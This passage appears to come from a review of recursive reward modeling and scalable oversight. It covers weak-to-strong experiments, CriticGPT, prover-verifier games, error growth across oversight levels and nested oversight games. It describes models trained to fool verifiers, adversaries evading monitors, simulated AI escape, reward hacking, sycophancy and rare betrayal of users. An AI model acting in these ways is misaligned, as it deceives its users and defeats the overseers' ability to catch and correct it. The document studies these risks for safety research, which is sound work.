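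He hoped to use each approach to check the other. The team could train one model with assisted judges and another by generalization, then ask both whether a piece of code contains a hidden flaw. Disagreement would show the team where to look, but agreement would be less informative because both models might have learned the same mistake.

### Weak models as teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea without human supervisors. A small model played the part of humanity and a large one the part of a superhuman system:

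1. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples.
2. They trained the large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

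In one of the team's smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A much stronger vision model reached 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after learning from correct ones. AlexNet's labels therefore gave the stronger model 7.6 of the 18.3 points it could have gained over AlexNet, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.42. If the stronger model had only copied AlexNet, the PGR would have been 0.

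The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The experiments covered three kinds of task: 22 collections of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense; chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move; and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

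| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Best method, and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, and up to 0.4 or more when the models were close in size | A chain of intermediate models, which helped most with large students |
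| ChatGPT reward modeling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers without the human preferences, which added about 0.1 to 0.2 |

The student did better than its teacher in nearly every case, even though training rewarded it for agreeing with the teacher. Burns and colleagues think the large student model already represents the difference between right and wrong answers from its earlier training, and that even faulty labels can bring this out.

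The reward modeling result matters most for RRM, because every level of the recursion trains a reward model on someone's judgements. In that setting, the student learned little beyond what its supervisor could teach. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models. Leike later called this "some amount of evidence" and warned that people are different from small models.

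The *confidence loss* lets the student trust itself when it disagrees with its teacher. Let $f$ be the student's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, $f_w$ the teacher's estimate, and $\hat f$ the student's own estimate turned into a definite 0 or 1. Training then minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. This amounts to training on a mixture of the two opinions. Suppose the teacher puts the probability of yes at 0.4 and the student puts it at 0.9. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 and $\hat f$ at 1, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$, and the student largely keeps its view.

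The method works only if the student's confident predictions are mostly right. It also requires a rough estimate of how many answers should be yes, so it suits questions with few possible answers better than essays or programs.

### When the student can predict its teacher

Any supervisor makes mistakes, and how much a student improves on its supervisor depends heavily on what kind they are. When Burns and colleagues trained students on labels with random errors, the students became much more accurate than the labels because the errors had no pattern to learn. When they instead made the student able to reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly, it hardly improved on the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes.

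Large students were surprisingly bad at imitating small teachers, and agreed with their errors less often than smaller students did. This probably made the main results too optimistic, because future models will have been trained on a huge amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human judgments. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question that revealed the teacher's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

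This is a serious problem for the idea that models will generalize past our mistakes on their own. A reward model is trained to predict what people will prefer, so training may push it to learn their errors too.

Another weakness is that the large models had already seen plenty of human work on these tasks. Human work would contain no examples of truly superhuman knowledge, so that knowledge might be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment avoided this problem, since the stronger vision model had never trained on labelled pictures. No experiment trained an agent against one of the resulting reward models, so the study doesn't show how well they would hold up against over-optimization. Anthropic took up weak-to-strong supervision again in 2026, with AI systems doing the research.

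### Supervision in small steps

Burns and colleagues also tested *bootstrapping*, an idea that RRM shares with several other alignment proposals. They passed the supervision through models of intermediate size instead of having the smallest model teach the largest directly. The smallest model labelled examples for the second, the second labelled new examples for the third, and the third did the same for the largest.

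The chain clearly helped on chess puzzles. When a very weak model taught the student directly, accuracy levelled off as the student grew, but with the chain it kept rising. The chain brought only small improvements on the language questions and none in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues describe the experiments on these other tasks as preliminary.

They argue that small steps had a clear advantage only in chess because it was the only task on which the PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student widened. The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose the first teacher is right 60% of the time, and the three larger models could reach 64%, 68% and 72% if trained on correct labels.

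| Invented example | PGR of each small step | PGR of one large step | Accuracy after three steps | Accuracy after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps hurt, as in chess | 0.4 | 0.05 | 67.3% | 60.6% |
| Gap makes no difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 62.2% | 61.2% |

Even in the second row the chain does slightly better, because the last student learns from a better teacher. So a constant PGR alone doesn't explain why the chain brought no gain in reward modeling. A difference of one point may have been too small for a preliminary experiment to detect. The intermediate models may also have passed on errors that were easier for the next student to learn, which would be a more serious problem for any recursive scheme.

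The chain resembles RRM in that a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. But no human is involved after the first set of labels, and the weaker model makes the judgments itself instead of helping a person make them. The experiment therefore tests passing supervision through several models without assisted evaluation. On the task most like RRM's, adding more models to the chain didn't help.

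### CriticGPT

The team's scalable oversight group worked directly on assisted evaluation. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. Unlike the critique model of 2022, CriticGPT was trained with RLHF and worked on real requests to ChatGPT. The researchers chose code partly with the automated alignment researcher in mind.

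Critiques of ordinary code are hard to rate. The code may have no serious bug, and a rater may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is justified. The researchers therefore had contractors put bugs in first:

1. A contractor edited an answer from ChatGPT to add subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this.
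2. The same contractor then rated three machine-written critiques of the altered code, along with one made from their own descriptions. They noted whether each critique mentioned the bug, left out serious problems, invented problems or complained about trifles, and how good it was overall.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT trained to score well on it.

The contractors had planted the bugs, so they knew what a good critique had to mention, which made critiques much easier to judge than the code. Planted bugs also improved agreement between raters, which had been a weak point in 2022. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

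At the end, software makes the critic quote and comment on further passages of the code, collects 28 versions of the critique, and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.7 and quotes five. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the shorter one wins 2.1 to 1.95, and with $\lambda$ at 0.2, the longer one wins 2.7 to 2.4. The longer critique will probably catch more bugs, but it will also raise more false alarms.

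For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code. When the bugs were planted, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. That test favoured CriticGPT because it had been trained on many such bugs. The fairer test used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a person had already caught.

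| Comparison on ChatGPT's own bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors fell behind mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the Python libraries. The researchers believe some people could still beat the model.

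### False alarms and human help

CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial problems less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than people did. In one published example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass this check, which was a real security hole. It also warned that opening files only for reading could create "unintended vulnerabilities", though opening them that way was harmless.

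To see whether people could filter out the bad comments, the researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. The contractors often deleted comments and sometimes added their own. Their critiques covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's and much better than human-only critiques. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's but more than human-only critiques. CriticGPT alone couldn't match this combination of coverage and accuracy at any setting of the length bonus. But raters didn't prefer the joint critiques to human-only ones any more often than they preferred CriticGPT's.

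Nobody knows how many false alarms are acceptable when people use such critiques to label training data. Testing this directly would mean collecting a separate set of labels for each setting and training a model on each, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed the critique to another contractor, who found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater marked flawless answers down this far only 6% of the time. The gap probably overstates how much the critiques helped, since the 24% comes only from answers the critic had already flagged.

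### Did it make people better judges?

The most direct test didn't confirm that a critic that finds more bugs leads to better comparisons. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to say which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem was correct, without running the code. One solution had passed all the tests and the other had failed. Leike later summed up the result as "a resounding 'maybe'", because contractors who saw critiques from an early version of the critic did slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

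The 2022 critique model had produced an equally unclear result on this kind of choice. McAleese and colleagues suspect that their comparison was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to each hard problem to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

The project also cast doubt on the discriminator-critique gap as a measure of how much information about flaws a model's critiques leave out. Leike had told Filan that training a discriminator should draw out all the information the network contains about a flaw. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell altered code from unaltered code. Critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. A discriminator can evidently miss flaws that a critic from the same model family can describe, so a small gap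 wouldn't prove that the critiques are complete.

The team also didn't train a successor on the assisted judgements. The obvious experiment was to train one code-writing model on ratings made with CriticGPT and another on ratings made without it, then compare their code. The team judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that this assumption could fail, since a critic may remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own. They called critique "only the first step" of RRM and didn't know when a further step would make sense or whether critique would work for it.

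### Solutions that are easy to check

Others on the Superalignment team worked on making answers easier to check instead of improving the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed that a model rewarded only for correct answers to school maths problems began to write solutions that people could hardly follow. They had a large *prover* play a game against a small *verifier*, which in the main run was a model with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. The prover sometimes had to write a correct solution that convinced the verifier and sometimes a wrong one that fooled it. After each round, a fresh verifier trained on the solutions from all rounds so far. Over the rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the honest ones, although the prover had trained only against the small model. A pilot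 study with some design flaws found that people got worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones. The honest prover solved more problems than before the game but fewer than the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The game also needs problems with known answers, so it can't yet supervise the tasks that RRM is for. Leike suggested letting the model work out the answer in its own way first and then write a separate solution for the checker, but the team hadn't tried this.

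### The end of the team

The team no longer existed when these last two papers came out in the summer of 2024. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May, less than a year into the four-year programme, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to new products. The complaint about computing power contrasts with the promise of 20%. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to continue the same line of research.

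He reviewed the team's experiments that July in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He now described the problem as answering yes-or-no questions when no correct answers are available to check against, such as whether a piece of alignment research is good or whether an agent harmed anyone. Some questions are too dangerous to settle by running the work to see what happens, and for others there will eventually be no expert who knows better. He still preferred to test assisted judges with planted flaws, and later wanted to train models to hide flaws as well as they can. The maths experiment had also persuaded him that small models could often stand in for people, which would make oversight research much faster.

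His plan was to combine assisted evaluation with whatever generalization could add. The aim was to get a model to use everything it is capable of on a task, which researchers call *elicitation*. Leike made what he called a "bold claim" about it, namely that solving elicitation would also solve much of the problem of deceptive models. He had three arguments:

- Developers also use models to monitor other models. If catching bad behaviour is easier than hiding it, a monitor that uses all its abilities will catch an agent of similar strength.
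- A model that puts all its abilities into the task has none left for plotting.
- Developers could bring out a model's talent for deception on purpose, in a test, and find out whether their defences hold.

The argument about monitoring fails wherever checking is harder than producing, as with the planted backdoor among Leike's own counterexamples from 2022. He conceded a gap in the argument about plotting, since a model could work honestly nearly all the time and turn on its users only rarely. He replied that it would still have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether to do so. That effort might be very small, though, and measuring the model's performance would probably not reveal it. The proposal to test deception directly seems the most useful of the three, because it can show developers that their defences fail before anything depends on them.

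## Whether errors grow or shrink from level to level

CriticGPT's developers never trained a successor on judgements made with its help, so they couldn't see what its false alarms would do one level up. Leike and colleagues had already asked in 2018 whether a narrow agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next one, or whether developers can set up the training so that small mistakes die out.

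### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues thought that if errors stay bounded and reward modeling works in a single round, people could argue that every agent in the hierarchy is aligned, much as mathematicians prove a statement about all natural numbers. A proof by induction shows that the statement holds for the number 1, and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For RRM, the two parts would be:

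- **Base case:** $A_1$ is aligned, because people can judge its work without help.
- **Step:** if $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, then people who judge $A_k$ with its help will train an aligned $A_k$.

Together these cover any number of levels, so nobody has to prove anything separately about level 7.

A statement about numbers is either true or false, but a trained agent is never perfectly aligned, so the statement to prove has to be something like "the agent makes serious mistakes in at most 5% of its work". The inductive step then has to show that a helper within this limit always leads to a successor within the same limit. It isn't enough to show that each agent is at most two percentage points worse than its helper, because over ten levels that would prove only that the last agent's error rate is at most 23%.

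Elsewhere in the paper, Leike and colleagues wrote that complete trust is impossible and that developers need only enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones. If every level met this standard, which is stricter than necessary, the error would keep falling. But the levels are hard to compare because the agents do different jobs. An agent that summarises 5% of chapters wrongly isn't obviously better or worse than one that leaves plot holes in 5% of its novels.

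### A simple model of the error

Let $e_k$ be the share of $A_k$'s work that contains a serious mistake. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + b, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

Here $b$ stands for the new mistakes that each level adds, for example because a labeller slips or the reward model is inaccurate. The multiplier $a$ is the rate at which the helper's mistakes carry over to the next agent. With $b$ at 0.02, the error develops like this:

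| Multiplier | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$ | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% | Stays at 4% |
| $a = 1$ | 6% | 10% | 20% | Rises by two points per level |
| $a = 1.2$ | 7.3% | 14.9% | 52% | Rises faster and faster |

When $a$ is below 1, the error approaches

$$\frac{b}{1-a}$$

which is also the lowest limit for which the induction step works. With $a$ at 0.5, a helper at the 4% limit leads to a successor with an error of half of 4% plus 2%, which is 4% again. With $a$ at 1 or above, no limit works. A multiplier just below 1 isn't very reassuring either, since at 0.9 the error settles at 20%.

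Over the three to five levels Leike had in mind, the multiplier matters less than it does over a long chain. The error at level 3 ranges from 3.5% to 7.3% across the three rows of the table, and halving $b$ would halve every number in it. In a short chain, careful work at each level may therefore help as much as stopping errors from spreading.

In a real chain, $a$ and $b$ wouldn't be constant. Higher levels involve harder judgements, so $b$ probably rises. Suppose $a$ stays at 0.5 but $b$ starts at 0.02 and grows by 0.01 per level. Each level halves the errors it inherits but adds more new ones than the level before, so the total error rises by two percentage points per level and reaches 20% at level 10. That is the same total as when every mistake carries over in full and $b$ stays at 0.02.

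### What makes the multiplier large or small

The main reason to expect a large multiplier is that the next agent trains against its evaluators. For example, a summariser might overlook plot holes only when they involve a dream sequence, which happens in 2% of ordinary novels. A novelist agent trained on judgements made with its summaries could learn that dream sequences hide plot holes and use them in half of its books. The flaw would then affect 25 times as large a share of novels, even though the summariser hadn't changed. This is over-optimization again, because the novelist agent is exploiting a flaw in how its work is evaluated. Leike and colleagues called the question of whether developers can prevent such exploits in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

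Random mistakes are less dangerous than systematic ones. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that reinforcement learning partly protects against them. Suppose an evaluator gives good plans a reward of 1 and bad plans 0, but gets 1% of its verdicts wrong at random. Good plans then earn 0.99 on average and bad ones 0.01, so the agent still learns to avoid bad plans. If an agent instead learned by imitating an evaluator that made bad decisions 1% of the time, it would make them 1% of the time too. This is an argument for RRM over versions of iterated amplification that use imitation, but it fails if the 1% consists of one kind of plan that the evaluator always gets wrong.

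Fresh human checks can lower the multiplier. If people compare 100 of the helper's reports with the original work, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one example of a mistake that occurs in 2% of reports. For a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 reports, the chance is only 1%. Exploits are easier to find once they become common, as in the Atari experiments, but they get harder to recognise with each level.

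Random checks will usually miss rare mistakes, so Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They also suggested ensembles, in which several agents do the same job.

An experiment in *Trust Functions* (2026) shows how much checking at each step can matter. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi had a small language model label chess puzzles for a larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, up to a model with 14 billion parameters. In one version, a separate small network estimated from the teacher's internal activations whether each answer was correct, and the student learned only from the answers that scored highest.

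| How the 14-billion-parameter model learned | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Chain of models, no filter | 39.1% |
| Directly from the smallest model, with filter | 44.1% |
| Chain of models, with filter | 48.2% |
| Correct solutions | 40.0% |

The chain beat direct teaching by one point without the filter and by four points with it. Filtered labels even worked better than correct solutions, mostly because the filter selected more useful puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the smallest model's answers with the official ones, the result was almost the same.

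The filter had been trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the chain had a source of truth outside itself. For the work RRM is meant for, people would have to provide that source. The filter also became less reliable when it moved to other kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. In the bootstrapping test by Burns and colleagues, which had no such filter, a chain helped in chess but not in reward modeling.

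### Helpers that miss the same flaws

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three helpers each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 2.7\%$$

of cases. If they share one blind spot, they all miss the same flaws, and the combined rate is still 30%.

Most ensembles will fall in between. Suppose three helpers each miss 30% of flaws. If 10% of all flaws are invisible to all three, and they miss the rest independently, together they miss 11%. Adding seven more helpers with the same blind spots would lower this only to 10%. In practice, AI judges' errors overlap a good deal. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much independent evidence as two would, and the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) about as much as three or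 four.

RRM makes it likely that the helpers share blind spots, because they may come from the same base model or even be copies of one network, and they have all learned from the approval of the same people.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano worked on a version of this problem two years before the RRM paper. If iterated amplification combines the answers of ten copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of failing badly, and a single failure spoils the result, the combination fails 9.6% of the time. The next agent then has that failure rate, so combining ten copies of it fails 63% of the time. After a third round, the rate is nearly 100%.

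His proposed remedy, which he called *reliability amplification*, is a more elaborate form of majority vote:

1. Take three copies of the agent and let them discuss the decision.
2. Each copy proposes an action.
3. Each copy votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable.
4. Pick one at random from the proposals with the most votes.

If two of the three copies are bad, the vote fails, but with a 1% failure rate this happens only about 0.03% of the time. The important case is a single bad copy. Choosing among the proposals at random would not help, so any improvement depends on whether the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals as good.

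Suppose they always can. Ten such votes, combined into one answer, fail about 0.3% of the time, so a full round of amplification reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.3%. Another round reduces it to 0.03%. But if the rate starts at 5%, one round raises it to 7% and the next to 13%. In this example, errors shrink if the starting rate is below about 3.5% and grow if it is above that, which is a good reason to put a lot of effort into making the agents at the lowest level reliable.

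Real agents would fall short of this ideal. Christiano listed several difficulties:

- There may be many acceptable answers. If an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't agree on which answers are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.
- Long tasks need a consistent plan. If the group adopts one copy's first move, it may depend on that copy to carry out the rest. The copies therefore need to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue.
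- The copies must be about equally capable. A malicious agent that is much smarter than the other two could make proposals with flaws they can't detect.
- Discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the task. Voting costs some ability, and the next round of amplification has to more than make up for it.

The scheme also assumes that failures are rare on every input. Voting reduces errors only on questions that each copy usually gets right. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time. Christiano thought that cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if reliability amplification didn't work well.

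### Different flaws, different multipliers

Training may remove one kind of flaw and strengthen another, which a single multiplier can't show. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by learning from whichever of its own answers scores highest. They deliberately gave 108 models one of four faults, then applied seven such methods. The training generally reduced *reward hacking*, which here means exploiting weaknesses in tests and graders. But all seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. The sycophantic models confirmed a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem.

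Africa and Mani also proved that choosing the top-scoring answer makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering and the judge chooses among three. If the judge always scores flattering answers above honest ones, 49% of the chosen answers will be flattering. If it always scores honest answers higher, fewer than 1% will be. If its scores are unrelated to flattery, the share stays at 20%.

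This result explains only part of what Africa and Mani measured. Much of the drop in reward hacking also appeared when models trained on their own answers with no selection. They suspect that faults which depend on the exact wording of a prompt tend to fade, while faults that show up under any wording get reinforced. Each model went through only one round of this training, so the experiment doesn't show what several rounds would do.

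Over a long chain, the flaws that grow will matter most, even if they start out rare. If one flaw affects 10% of outputs and halves at each level, while another affects 1% and grows by a fifth, then after ten levels the first affects about 0.01% of outputs and the second 6.2%. Developers who watched only the total error would see it fall for the first four levels before it began to rise.

The closest thing to a proof that errors shrink comes from research on *self-rewarding* models, which score their own answers and then train on the scores. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, showed that after $T$ rounds a certain quantity $\kappa$ satisfies

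$$\kappa_T \le U + q^T(\kappa_0 - U)$$

with $q$ below 1. The recurrence above has a solution of the same form, with $a$ in place of $q$. In both, the influence of the starting point shrinks by a constant factor each round until only a fixed remainder is left.

But $\kappa$ measures how unsure the model is, not how often it is wrong. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability that the model assigns to its top answer. A model that assigns its top answer a probability of 25% on every question has a $\kappa$ of 4, and one that is always certain has a $\kappa$ of 1, whether or not it is right. The reward in this theory is how probable the model rates its own answer, and Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds don't aim to fit any outside preference. The theorem therefore shows that a model can become steadily more confident without human feedback, which is useful if its top answers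 are good, but it gives no reason to expect mistaken answers to disappear.

### Nested scalable oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often a whole chain of oversight would succeed. They studied *nested scalable oversight* (NSO), in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, and people then trust the stronger model to oversee the next. They count RRM among the methods that share this idea.

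They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. As in chess, each side has an Elo rating for the game, and the difference between the ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{adversary}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. If the adversary is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins 9% of the time.

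A model's game rating depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They fit this relationship with up to three straight line segments. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and its game rating stays flat. The rating then rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, after which it is flat again. They found all three segments when they tested this shape on a simple counting game played by programs that language models wrote.

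The whole chain works only if every step does, so the chance of success over $n$ steps is a product:

$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Using more steps makes each jump in ability smaller, which raises the chance of winning each game, but it also increases the number of games to win.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the target is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, and both sides gain one point of skill at the game for each point of general ability, so both slopes are 1. The remaining variable is the *domain gap*, the difference between the target's skill at evading oversight and the first overseer's skill at catching it.

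If the domain gap is 300 points, an overseer that faces the target in a single step is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, the overseer first faces a model halfway to the target. That model's skill at evasion is 250 points below the target's, so the overseer is only 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time. If it wins, the halfway model becomes the new overseer. The new overseer is 250 points more skilled than the original, so it is also 50 points behind the target and wins 43% of the time. The chance of winning both games is 18%.

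If the domain gap is 0, a single step is an even contest. With two steps, each overseer is 250 points ahead and wins 81% of the time, or 65% for both. With three steps, the lead is 333 points and the chance of winning each game is 87%, which gives 66% overall. For slopes of 1, with $G$ for the general gap and $D$ for the domain gap, the formula is

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

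| Domain gap | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15.1% | **18.4%** | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 65.3% | **66.3%** | 64.6% |

Splitting the jump helps in both cases because the overseer would have the advantage against an adversary of equal general ability, by 200 points in the first row and 500 in the second. If the adversary had the advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best. Even in games that strongly favour the overseer, the best number of steps for a gap of 500 in general ability is only about three.

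### Four games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. They used the fitted lines to estimate how well NSO would work with the best number of steps when the target is 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's job | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
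| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The Debate result is less encouraging given that a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In a post about the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team writes that success falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, though in the paper Debate levels off near 50%. For comparison, the paper cites a US safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

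These percentages are not forecasts. The models tested scored from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so an estimate for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond the data. The team measured only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They acknowledge that real steps may affect each other, which could make errors grow or shrink. The team prompted the adversaries to behave badly, but a model that had learned to deceive during training might do so better or more persistently.

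Two further assumptions matter for RRM. First, the games measure whether an overseer can catch a bad model. Nobody trained a model on the overseer's verdicts, so the games don't show whether the overseer can produce a good one. Second, NSO multiplies the probabilities of success at each level, so one lost game ruins the chain, and adding levels beyond the best number only lowers the chance of success. In the recurrence, a multiplier below 1 lets a later level correct part of an earlier level's errors. NSO's product is therefore probably too pessimistic about ordinary mistakes, which people can find and fix later. It fits better if one failure leaves a deceptive model in charge of training the next.

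Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the whole process and any failure means permanent loss of control. If each repetition has a 10% risk of failure, the chance of no failure drops below one half after seven repetitions.

### Guarantees and warnings from 2026

The induction argument depends on establishing the inductive step, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general method can do so. It names RRM among the schemes to which this applies. The paper claims that certifying each stage as safe does not guarantee that the chain will stay safe. If an overseer can run any computation and modify itself, no procedure can decide in every case whether the overseer's verdicts will survive its next modification. Developers could check again after the modification, but the new system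 would already be acting by then.

A result like this rules out a method that works for every possible system, but there could still be a convincing argument about a particular one. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, yet programmers can prove that many programs do. In RRM, developers also train each agent themselves and can test it before they rely on its help. But they would have to defend the induction step separately for each new agent, with evidence from tests and statistics rather than proof.

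Human checks between levels may not last. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn of a "misalignment cycle" in which AI agents build their own successors, and each generation inherits the previous one's misalignment while becoming more capable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also raises the opposite possibility, that a capable and well-aligned model might find new ways to keep its successors safe. In the recurrence, the first outcome would mean a multiplier above 1 and the second a multiplier below 1. Neither prediction includes an estimate of the multiplier's size.

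## Experiments with repeated rounds of AI evaluation, 2024 to 2026

Estimating the multiplier requires running several rounds and tracking how the mistakes change. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments with two to ten rounds of AI evaluation. Most use far less human judgement than RRM calls for, and some use none after the start.

### Critiques of critiques

RRM assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether judging a critique is easier still, and whether this continues at every further step. (A different Wen led the 2024 experiment on misleading answers.) They had 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, work on multiple-choice questions in four stages:

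1. One person answers the question and explains their reasoning.
2. Another person reads two such answers and writes a critique, which ends with an answer of their own.
3. Another reads the two answers and two critiques, then writes a second-order critique, again with an answer.
4. For a third-order critique, the reader also gets two second-order critiques.

Later stages draw on more people's work, so they should do better even if critiques add nothing. A second-order critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five units of effort in total. The fair comparison is therefore with a majority vote that takes the same effort, such as a vote among five people who answer directly.

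| Task | Single answer | Critique | Second-order critique | Best equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose with critique depth on every task. But second-order critiques beat the best vote by only 0 to 4 points, and with 64 questions per task, each question accounts for 1.6 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from consulting more people. Third-order critiques, which the team tried on the English exam and school maths, beat the best vote by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively.

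Judging seemed to get easier. On the English exam, the time per question fell from 18 minutes at the first stage to 14 at the last, and average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5, although a third of the final answers were still wrong.

Wen and colleagues then had AI models write everything except the last step. They chose maths and English questions that the models answered better than these people did.

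| Questions and model | People alone | With AI answers | With AI critiques too | With second-order AI critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
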